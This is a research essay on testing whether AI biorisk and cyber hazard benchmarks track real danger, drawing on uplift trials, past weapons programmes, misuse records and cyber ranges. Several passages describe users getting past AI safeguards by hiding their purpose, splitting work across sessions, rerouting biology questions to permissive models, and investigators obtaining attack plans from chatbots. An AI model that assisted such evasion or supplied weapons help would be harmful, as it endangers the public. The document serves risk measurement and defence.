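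Running a full trial for every model would be slow. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, which is why METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to develop the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. It proposes running trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model in between.

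In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, SecureBio uses the term "correlates of uplift" for benchmark results that would track how much a model helps people in a laboratory. The term comes from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is an immune measurement, such as an antibody level, that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. With a correlate of uplift, developers could estimate a new model's uplift in days, before releasing it.

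SecureBio suggests starting with detailed records from a trial. If one model helped participants avoid a common mistake and another didn't, the first should also do better on a benchmark question about that mistake. Researchers could also search Active Site's chat logs for places where participants followed wrong advice, put the same questions to a newer model, and assess whether a correct answer would have rescued the experiment. The last step requires judgement, since a participant with the right answer might still have failed for another reason.

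With data on separate steps, researchers could estimate the link statistically. For participant *i* at step *j*, one possible model is

log odds of success = *a*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ + *A*ᵢ(*b* + *c* × *s*ⱼ)

In this model *a*ᵢ is the person's skill and *d*ⱼ is how easy the step is. *A*ᵢ is 1 if the person has AI and 0 otherwise, and *s*ⱼ is the AI model's score on benchmark questions about that step. If *c* is clearly above zero, AI helps most at the steps where its benchmark score is high, and scores on those questions might be a usable correlate of uplift. Active Site's results weakly suggest such a pattern, since participants got good instructions for cell culture and poor ones for molecular cloning. But a pattern across the steps of one trial might not hold across models, and a developer with a new model needs to know whether it does.

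Testing that requires trials of several models, because each model provides only one data point. Two points always give a perfect correlation, positive or negative. If five models gave a correlation of 0.9 between benchmark scores and uplift, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.99. With ten models, it would run from about 0.62 to 0.98. If each trial tested one model and researchers ran two trials a year, the tenth would start four and a half years after the first. By then, some of the benchmarks would probably be too easy to be useful.

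Each data point is also imprecise. Active Site's estimate for the core sequence has a standard error of about 0.61 on a logarithmic scale. If true uplift varied across models with a standard deviation of 0.5 on that scale (an invented figure), a benchmark that tracked true uplift perfectly would correlate with measured uplift at only 0.63 (√(0.5² / (0.5² + 0.61²))). Active Site's result also cannot be matched to a single benchmark score, because its AI group used a mix of models from three companies.

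Testing several models in the same trial would help. METR notes that most costs are fixed, so adding a model is straightforward once participants are there. However, dividing the same participants among more models makes each estimate less precise. Researchers would also need models that differ in more than general ability, such as a pair trained with and without virology papers.

Even a few laboratory checks could show that some benchmarks are not worth keeping. Anthropic plans to stop using SecureBio's test of how well models can evade DNA-order screening, because it doubts that the scores indicate whether a model's designs would work biologically. Claude Mythos 5.1 met all five of the test's criteria for only one of ten target pathogens, but the automated grading can reject valid designs and pass ones that would not work. Building a sample of harmless designs in a laboratory would show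 how often the grading is wrong, and would cost far less than a trial with 153 people.

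## What can past weapons programmes show?

No uplift trial has followed a biological weapon from the first idea to its release. Some past weapons programmes attempted that whole sequence, and their records give clues to where they got stuck. Analysts can use these records for retrodiction, which means testing a theory against past events. A hazard proxy does well in this test if it measures abilities that past programmes lacked. If the programmes mostly failed at steps the proxy leaves out, a high score is weaker evidence of danger.

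An analyst first needs a list of steps that does not come from the tests. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) divides the route to deliberate harm into planning (settling on an idea, then gathering information) and physical execution (acquiring materials, producing the agent and turning it into a weapon), followed by release and possible spread. For each past programme, the analyst records which steps it completed, failed or never reached. Ideally, whoever records this does not know what the tests measure, because hindsight makes it easy to blame a failure on whatever skill a test covers.

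### Aum Shinrikyo's biological and chemical weapons

By 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological programme. The paper draws on interviews that a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, conducted with cult members, some of them in prison. The programme's head had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

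In 1990 the cult sprayed large volumes of a liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin near targets that included the Japanese parliament and two US naval bases. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria in Tokyo. Apparently nobody fell ill. Bleek thinks this is most likely because the cult never had a harmful strain of either bacterium. It avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared the police could trace a purchase, and its anthrax was a vaccine strain. Fear of the police also led the cult to dismantle its weapons facilities in 1990, when it expected a raid after officers arrested three leaders over a land deal.

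Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the cult's failure as a sign that bioweapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many had alleged. Bleek gives equal weight to the cult's mistakes, which a later group might avoid. For example, the cult sprayed its botulinum liquid even though mice exposed to it had shown no ill effects.

Bleek also calls the failure "over determined" because even with a dangerous strain, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it and would have spread it badly. A programme that fails at an early step provides little evidence about later ones, so an analyst who codes only the first failure will overrate the early steps as obstacles. Suppose a hypothetical group has a 20% chance of passing each of four steps, giving it an overall chance of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If AI removed the first obstacle entirely, the overall chance would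 rise fivefold, but only to 0.8%.

The cult did succeed with a chemical weapon, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500 in its sarin attack on the subway, according to Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Both programmes had the same leaders, money and need for secrecy, so poor organisation cannot fully explain why the biological one failed. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that trained people can follow a recipe for a chemical agent, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". If so, a high score on a written chemistry test may be more worrying than the same score in biology. The contrast is imperfect, because several of the cult's other chemical agents failed in assassination attempts, and Fox News reports that Danzig's study attributed the success with sarin to persistence.

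Aum's record also raises a doubt about relying on virology tests. The head of its biological programme had trained in virology but lacked practical knowledge of bacteria. Someone with that background might do well on the VCT and still fail as Aum did.

### Biopreparat

Biopreparat was the nominally civilian organisation that ran much of the Soviet Union's biological weapons work from the 1970s. It had dangerous strains, trained scientists and state backing. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, and a colleague interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists. Her paper *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and handed it over to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan.

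The factory received detailed protocols and samples, but took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the protocol to local equipment, skills and conditions took another three years of experiments, and the finished weapon differed from the original.

Scientists in other state programmes also learned slowly. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the Soviet institute Vector recruited leading virologists, who still needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from experienced weapons scientists. American weapons scientists told her that they had needed about two decades. The Soviet chapter of her book *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014) is subtitled "failed integration", her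 term for the difficulty of making the separate stages work together. The Soviet Union eventually produced weapons, but War on the Rocks notes that Biopreparat never deployed them operationally, so there is no record of how they performed in an attack.

Stepnogorsk started with good written instructions, which is the most important detail for hazard testing. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) graded the stepwise instructions a language model wrote for common laboratory procedures. Judging by Stepnogorsk, high marks on such a test would be weak evidence that a reader could carry out the instructions.

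### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), 22 people developed anthrax and five died. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008, as prosecutors were about to charge him, so no court tested the conclusion.

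If the US Justice Department was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, no technical step stopped him. He had the bacteria, the training and a specialised laboratory, and he needed neither a team nor much money. An AI model would probably have helped him little, so a low hazard score for a model would not show that the risk from insiders like him is low.

But the case is hard to code with confidence. The National Research Council recounts that the Justice Department had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and paid him $5.82 million to settle a lawsuit. The council's committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. It also found no scientific basis for estimating the skill involved, and thought the preparation could have taken from two or three days to several months.

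### Failure causes and current tests

| Cause of failure | Where it appeared | What current hazard tests measure |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful strain | Aum | Knowledge of how people obtain agents, and evasion of DNA-order screening on a computer |
| Little practical experience with the agent | Aum, Vector's early years | Written troubleshooting, mostly for viruses; bench work only in rare trials |
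| Protocol did not transfer to a new site | Stepnogorsk | Very little, since exam questions supply the relevant details |
| Poor dispersal | Aum | Little, apart from expert grading of some written attack plans |
| Secrecy and fear of arrest | Aum | Parts of some planning exercises |
| Ignoring signs of failure | Aum | Almost nothing |

The anthrax letters do not appear in the table because the attacker succeeded at every step, though on a small scale.

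The tests cover the technical steps better than the organisational ones. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found that published studies of language models concentrated on access to information and planning, an early part of the route, and called for analysis of the whole chain. Coverage has since improved. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can choose and operate specialised biological software. None of the three cases failed for lack of a novel design, so retrodiction does not support such a test. It does not count against the test either, because future attackers may take a different route.

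Li and colleagues anticipate the objection that WMDP tests knowledge when the real obstacle is materials or equipment. They reply that some knowledge helps people get round those obstacles, and that automation and outsourcing may weaken them. The first part of the reply fits Aum, whose main problem was apparently the strain. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) proposes a measure closer to the neglected rows of the table. It would test whether AI helps people write attack plans, including how to avoid detection, that an expert panel considers satisfactory.

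### Can AI supply tacit knowledge?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that troubles like Stepnogorsk's are typical. Her article describes tacit knowledge as spread across individuals, teams and an organisation's habits, so no single person has all of it. She expects novices to fail with AI instructions because they cannot tell good advice from bad and lack the skill to adapt it. In covert programmes, secrecy also keeps colleagues from sharing what they learn and leads managers to prefer loyal staff to competent ones. In the interview, she mentions a South African weapons facility run by a dentist.

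One of her examples supports both sides. Western scientists doubted Soviet measurements of the quality of sapphire, a material used in lasers, until a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory after the Cold War. The measurement involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread, and the trick was to use human skin oil instead of animal grease. The trick can be explained in one sentence, but the British scientists still needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results.

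*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) makes the opposing case. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for a 2011 attack without formal expertise. They also list "elements of success" that a model can put into words, including how to acquire materials and perform procedures. In their dialogues with three models from 2024, they found the guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA accurate. An earlier version of the paper, from June 2025, warned that it might already be too late for better benchmarks to help.

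This evidence does not show that a novice could do the biological work. The Norwegian case is chemical, like Aum's one success. The poliovirus exercise tested whether the instructions were accurate, not whether anybody could follow them. Stepnogorsk also had detailed instructions.

The historical evidence is incomplete because an AI model, unlike a paper protocol, can answer questions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a machine could take over judgements such as whether cells look healthy. But that skill may be less of a barrier than she suggests, since more than half of the novices in Active Site's trial succeeded at cell culture without a mentor or AI. The anthrax letters also weaken her claim that no individual can hold all the necessary knowledge, at least for a small attack by a specialist.

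The two sides are partly discussing different weapons. The Soviet and American programmes aimed to make weapons that they could produce in quantity, store and disperse. Scale and organisation may matter less to somebody who wants to start an epidemic, because they could use a virus that spreads from person to person.

A harmless repeat of the Stepnogorsk transfer could help settle the dispute. Researchers could send many laboratories the same protocol for a difficult but safe product, then randomly assign each laboratory to work alone, with an AI model or with a visiting scientist who developed the protocol. The visitor should help much more than the model if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, whereas if Brent and McKelvey are right, the model should close most of the gap between working alone and working with the visitor. Researchers could also plant errors in AI-generated instructions and compare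 how often novices and experts notice them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also wants researchers to observe working scientists who use AI and record what goes wrong and how the scientists fix it.

### How often terrorists have tried

CTC Sentinel's *The Biological Threat* (2022) defines bioterrorism as terrorist acts involving disease-causing microorganisms or toxins produced by living organisms. It reports figures from two datasets:

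- The Global Terrorism Database contains more than 200,000 events from 1970 to 2019, of which 38, or about 0.02%, involved biological weapons. It covers only attacks and attempted attacks.
- POICN, a database of incidents involving non-state actors and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, contained 107 bioterrorist incidents at its 2017 update. It also counts plots, attempts to acquire an agent and other preparations.

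Neither figure is a success rate. The 0.02% mostly reflects which weapons terrorists choose. They may avoid biology because it is difficult, bombs suit them better, or an epidemic could harm their own supporters. The totals also depend on counting rules, such as whether the anthrax letters count as one attack or at least four.

The first dataset records 38 biological events over 50 years, or about 0.76 a year. None killed 1,000 people, so the 95% upper bound on the share that would is 7.6% (1 − 0.05^(1/38)). Multiplying the two figures gives a bound of about 5.8% a year for attacks on that scale. Applying the rule of three to the 50 years alone gives almost the same bound, 6%, so counting the smaller attacks barely tightens it. Both bounds are well above the two expert estimates for a far deadlier epidemic, 0.3% and 1.5% a year. For this reason, risk models such as Righetti's combine case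 histories with expert judgement.

Many of the people in these datasets were not attempting mass murder. About 17% of the POICN incidents involved idiosyncratic motives such as personal grudges or delusions. In a study of chemical and biological attackers with such motives, 27 of 51 cases involved contaminated food or products. A successful attempt to poison one person provides no evidence about how hard it is to kill thousands.

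### The limits of the record

The most relevant cases are few. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or aerosolised biological weapons: Aum Shinrikyo's programme and the 2001 anthrax letters. Researchers know about Aum's programme in detail because the cult committed other crimes and its members went to prison. Police took samples after neighbours complained about the smell from its anthrax spraying, but did not test them until after the cult's subway attack. A group that failed quietly and disbanded would probably be missing from the record.

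Much of the Soviet evidence comes from participants' recollections, and their judgements can depend on how an interviewer asks the question. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said it would be easy, then changed his mind as he went through each stage. Veterans of the American programme reacted the same way. Governments may know of other cases, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks remains confidential.

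The obstacles have also changed. Aum's programme predates today's market in synthetic DNA and the screening of orders that came with it. Even a test that perfectly matched the failures of 1993 might miss the step at which a group would fail now.

Even a complete record would not show the effect of AI, since none of these programmes had it. If one programme in five passed a step, perfect assistance could raise the success rate there at most fivefold, but the record cannot show how much of that increase, if any, a particular model would provide. Retrodiction can therefore show that a test covers a step where programmes failed, but that finding would be the same whether a model scored 5% or 95% on the test.

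## What can records of attempted misuse show?

People with dangerous or doubtful projects can now consult AI models, which people in past weapons programmes could not do. The companies that run the models can see some of what these users ask. This misuse telemetry is evidence about real users pursuing their own goals, which neither benchmarks nor uplift trials provide.

### From a flagged request to a case

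A detailed public example is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case began in May 2026 when a classifier (an automated filter that screens conversations) blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. This combination led Anthropic to examine the accounts and networks behind the conversation.

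The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform disguised its users' locations and sent their requests through a service that retains no conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days.

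A case is therefore published only after something flags the activity, a reviewer finds it suspicious, investigators link the accounts, and the company chooses the case for publication. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found. Because of this selection, published cases are a poor basis for estimating the rate of misuse.

### Five biology cases

| Research | What the classifier did | What Claude contributed |
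|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya virus | Blocked the requests about the grant application | Later, editing of research write-ups |
| How avian influenza adapts to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Did not block it | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| Compounds from animal venoms | Largely let it proceed | Help with building a catalogue and a design tool |
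| Redesigned toxins | Largely let it proceed | Help with the research and with quarterly progress reports |

Anthropic estimated that uplift in the influenza case was limited, and much lower than a stronger model would have provided. Across the dual-use work it found, the help ranged from organising documents to "true research assistance and acceleration". Investigators made these estimates by reading conversations, with no comparison group. The influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks and presumably found it useful, but nobody knows how far the same person would have got with a search engine or a rival model. The investigators also knew which model had helped. A company that wanted to check hazard tests against such estimates would need reviewers who judge the help without knowing which model provided it.

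The five cases involve working scientists, at least one of whom described having access to a high-containment laboratory. None involves a novice like the one in OpenAI's threat model, or shows the first warning sign that Panjabi proposed, an untrained person using AI to get past experimental problems. The cases do not rule out attempts by novices, because Anthropic chose to publish cases in which the user's purpose was less clear, and it regards openly stated malice as a sign that a user is unsophisticated.

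These scientists wanted help with grant applications, study design, data analysis and progress reports, whereas the VCT tests laboratory troubleshooting. Experienced scientists may not want help with troubleshooting, or the classifier, which blocks much of the most dangerous laboratory content, may have blocked those requests. A breakdown of blocked requests by type of task would help to distinguish these explanations.

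### Intent in dual-use work

Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. The research on poxviruses, for example, concerned a gene whose removal weakens the virus. Knowing what such genes do is equally useful for weakening a virus and for strengthening one. Asking users about their intent might not settle the matter even if they answered truthfully, since most of the thousands of researchers at the Soviet Union's Biopreparat believed their work was basic or defensive.

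A criterion has to separate cases where the outcome occurred from those where it did not. Harmful dual-use projects are probably rare, so even skilled reviewers would mistakenly flag many legitimate ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 dual-use projects are secretly aimed at weapons, and that reviewers classify 90% of each kind correctly. They would flag nine of the ten weapons projects and 99 of the other 990. Only 9 of the 108 flagged projects, or 8%, would be weapons projects. A hazard test that correlated well with the number of flagged projects would mainly predict how much legitimate but sensitive biology people do with a model.

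Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The search is more useful for measurement than the five case studies because it covers a fixed period and a defined group of users. However, Anthropic would need to repeat it in the same way every few months to show a trend, and it doesn't say how many of the efforts had dual-use potential.

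### A rocket test in Yemen

Intent is easier to judge in conventional weapons work. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was developing a guided rocket and two kinds of missile, and was using Claude to do the work of human software engineers. The group ran several copies of the model at once and gave each a role, such as writing code or reviewing it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but others got through, partly because the group hid its purpose and divided the work among many sessions.

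The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic banned the accounts and has no evidence that the group fielded a weapon.

Unlike the biology cases, this case includes a physical outcome. But one failed test is little evidence about uplift. The software or another part of the rocket may have been at fault. Without Claude, the group might have reached the same point later, hired an engineer, or never fired a rocket.

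The report's six cases on conventional weapons are the Yemen case, three from China and two from Russia. In the four that involved developing weapons, the users already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, and Claude supplied software and technical writing. This fits SecureBio's expectation that the first offenders will already be almost capable. The pattern also suggests that, for such users, testing what a model adds to a competent team would be more relevant than testing what it teaches a beginner.

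Alongside the report, Anthropic's researchers developed tests of conventional weapons work and found that models are consistently improving at them. Comparing test scores with misuse may be more feasible for conventional weapons than for biology, because the purpose of the work is more obvious and a weapons programme sometimes visibly succeeds or fails.

### Chatbots in violent plots

Police and court records can reveal misuse that a provider missed. ICCT's October 2026 dataset covers violent plots in Europe and North America in which terrorists or extremists used generative AI operationally. It leaves out the much more common use of AI to make propaganda. ICCT analysed twelve plots and also reviewed chatbot tests and expert assessments of what might come next.

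Public accounts of attacks in these regions show mostly ordinary uses of AI. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Las Vegas bomber asked AI for guidance on explosives and evading the police. A 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates in May 2025.

It is much less clear whether the chatbot made a difference. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, normally requires that the harm would not have happened without the AI system. Its editors judged ChatGPT's role in Las Vegas secondary but listed the case because they considered it significant. The Pirkkala attacker used a knife and so needed little technical help. These cases are consistent with the West Point article's sceptical conclusion.

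A chatbot might matter more by strengthening someone's wish to attack than by teaching them how. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that conversational AI can shape a user's grievances and intent even when no extremist is directing the process. If so, AI could raise the number of attempts without giving anyone a new skill, and a test of virology or coding would not detect the change.

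ICCT's regional limits exclude some deadly cases. For example, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned group used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the November 2025 explosion at New Delhi's Red Fort.

Interviews can also reveal misuse that companies may not have noticed. *The handler was the app*, by dexteringram, describes research by Antonia Juelich of Cambridge, who drew on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival jihadist faction. In one episode, fighters followed AI advice on jumping trenches by motorcycle, practised until they stopped falling in, and captured a base. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes Juelich's conclusion that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", although some former members said the group had previously considered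 mass-casualty weapons. The interviews cover only people who left and agreed to talk, but they show an armed group using AI in its operations, which a count of foiled plots in Europe would miss.

### The missing denominator

An analyst needs the total number of plots to turn a count into a rate. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) reports 45 terrorist attacks and 486 arrests for terrorism-related offences in the European Union in 2025. Dividing ICCT's smaller count by the number of arrests would not give a valid rate, because the two figures cover different regions, periods and kinds of event.

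Even an accurate figure for the share of plotters who use chatbots would be hard to interpret. If chatbot use doubled among the public, it would probably rise among plotters too, whether or not the chatbots helped them. Analysts would need to compare how far plotters got with AI against how far similar plotters got without it.

Providers also usually don't know what the users of flagged accounts go on to do. According to The Daily Wire's *The Next Radical Shooter May Have An AI Assistant*, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account linked to the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, months before the February 2026 attack, which killed eight people. OpenAI banned the account for violating its policies on violent content and did not tell the police at the time. The outcome is known in this case, but measuring how well such flags predict violence would require the outcomes for every account that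 OpenAI banned on the same grounds. If there were 10,000 of them (an invented figure) and one user went on to attack, a ban would indicate a 0.01% chance of an attack.

### Investigators posing as attackers

Some apparent misuse is testing. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) obtained attack plans from four leading chatbots, and GAO published the results in November 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that each platform took less than 12 hours to produce a plan. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible. The platforms assembled existing information in hours instead of weeks or months.

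The GAO test shows that a determined user could get past the safeguards in place in spring 2026. It does not show how many people with violent aims have tried, and it did not compare the investigators' plans with plans that similar people made without AI. Tests by Tech Against Terrorism have the same limits. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed those tests.

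Covert testing can distort providers' records of attempted misuse. GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, which refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. Unless GAO identified itself, a provider could have counted its investigators as people planning bombings. But testers know how many harmful requests they made, so they can calculate the share that was detected, which is missing from ordinary misuse records.

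### How safeguards reverse the pattern

The number of cases that a provider records is roughly

recorded cases = attempts × share made on the provider's models × chance of detection

A comparison between two models reflects the number of attempts only if the other two terms are the same for both, but in practice all three differ.

Safeguards change which models people use. The influenza researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger models blocked the research. As a hypothetical example, 100 scientists have worrying projects, and without safeguards 80 would use a provider's strong model and 20 its weak one. If a filter on the strong model drives away 70 of the 80, and 40 of those switch to the weak model and 30 to a rival, the provider would record 10 projects on its strong model and 60 on its weak one. An analyst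 might wrongly conclude that people prefer weaker models for dangerous work.

Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic has published involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and that case was the illicit copying of a model's abilities. A naive comparison of hazard scores with recorded misuse would therefore give a negative correlation. Anthropic attributes the absence of malicious cyber activity on these models partly to their safeguards, and some of the models are not available to the general public.

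Counting blocked requests as well as successful ones would only partly solve the problem, because users learn to avoid the blocks. After the first round of bans, the developer of the platform in the chikungunya case changed it to send biology questions to more permissive models. The developer then wrote a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. When this rerouting works, the most worrying requests don't appear in Anthropic's records.

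Providers also don't see what people do with models that they download and run themselves. Anthropic's report describes a Chinese weapons researcher who ran such a model alongside Claude. As downloadable models improve, a provider's records could show misuse falling while total misuse rises.

Changes in detection also affect how many cases are recorded. Anthropic designed its biology classifier mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, so it largely did not flag the work on new toxins. The company has recently launched classifiers for explosives and weapons development. If its next report contains more cases of this kind, part of the increase may come from closer monitoring.

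These gaps matter less for claims that a single good example can settle. The records show that some people with access to a specialised laboratory want to use American AI models for sensitive research, and that a ban does not always keep them out for long. They also identify precursors, the earlier and more common events that could lead to an attack. The nuclear industry studies precursors too, because they happen earlier and more often than accidents. But the records cannot show whether a model that scores 60% on the VCT attracts or enables more misuse than one that scores 30%.

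### Data that would allow a real test

A provider could test whether capability affects misuse by releasing a new model to a randomly chosen half of its users a few weeks early. Both halves would have the same safeguards, and the same classifier would screen all their conversations. Reviewers who did not know which model a user had would count serious attempts, including blocked ones, and judge how far each project progressed.

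Such an experiment would need a huge number of users. Suppose that one account in a million makes a serious attempt during the trial and that the new model raises this rate by half. With 100 million accounts in each group, the provider would expect 100 attempts with the old model and 150 with the new one, a difference of about three standard errors. With 10 million accounts in each group, it would expect 10 and 15, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

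The provider would also have to check that detection was equally good for both models, for example by having testers make the same set of harmful requests to each. It could estimate how many attempts it missed by using two independent detection methods. If a classifier found 60 suspicious accounts, an investigation of account networks found 40, and 12 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 60 × 40 / 12, or 200. Users careful enough to evade one method will often evade the other, so the true figure would probably be higher.

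Companies would have to pool their results to track users who move to a rival, and keep enough data to investigate accounts that now leave no record. Police and intelligence services would need to report what happened to the people involved. Even then, the experiment would measure only attempts made under observation and with safeguards in place. The cyber cases in Anthropic's report show more than attempts, because in many of them the attackers reached their victims.

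## Can cyberattacks, which do occur, test the proxies?

AI-assisted cyberattacks happen often enough for researchers to compare cyber tests with real events. If the tests track danger, scores should rise before the speed, scale or skill of attacks does. Timing alone would be weak evidence, because scores rise with almost every new generation of models. A more demanding prediction is that attacks increase only once attackers can use a high-scoring model, and increase most in the kinds of work the test covers.

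### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network with four sections and about 20 machines for practising attacks (Folkerts et al., 2026). An AI model starts with access to the network and must steal sensitive data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps as grouped into nine milestones, so an unfinished attack still earns a partial score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) calls the range the best public proxy for this kind of autonomous capability, but not a direct estimate of how often real cybercrime succeeds.

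AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a later version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the first solutions.

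| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Never finished; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 runs; 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished all 12 runs |

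Ten runs give only a rough success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. These results alone therefore do not show that the later version of Mythos Preview was better. Long chains of steps also magnify small improvements, much as the VCT's marking rule does. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would finish 30% of its runs if it completed each step 96.3% of the time, and 60% if it completed each step 98.4% of the time.

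Zero Energy has a different problem as a proxy, because it has produced no intermediate scores to compare with attacks. In OpenAI's reports, published less than two months apart, GPT-5.6 did not solve the range and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware where models can still improve. Success on its hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges.

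The ranges leave out much of what stops real attackers. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), Zero Energy had no security team watching either, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The model's fastest run there took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

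Scores can also understate the danger. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model saving time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same system. A company that has only partly cleaned up after a break-in might therefore be easier to attack than a fresh test network.

### What attackers did with AI

Anthropic defines cyber uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and judges this by speed, scale and depth. In one case from its September 2026 report, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. A Russian espionage group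 stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

Anthropic concludes that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is plausible, but the investigators had no comparison group, as in the biology cases. Since ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, an analyst could compare how long the group spent on each victim before and after it adopted AI. The comparison would be imperfect, because the group may also have recruited more skilled people or bought better tools in the meantime.

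The attackers in these cases used Anthropic's weaker models, so an analyst should compare the attacks with those models' scores, not with the strongest model's record score. Autonomy is also an imperfect guide to harm. The Last Ones measures how far a model gets alone, but Anthropic found that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

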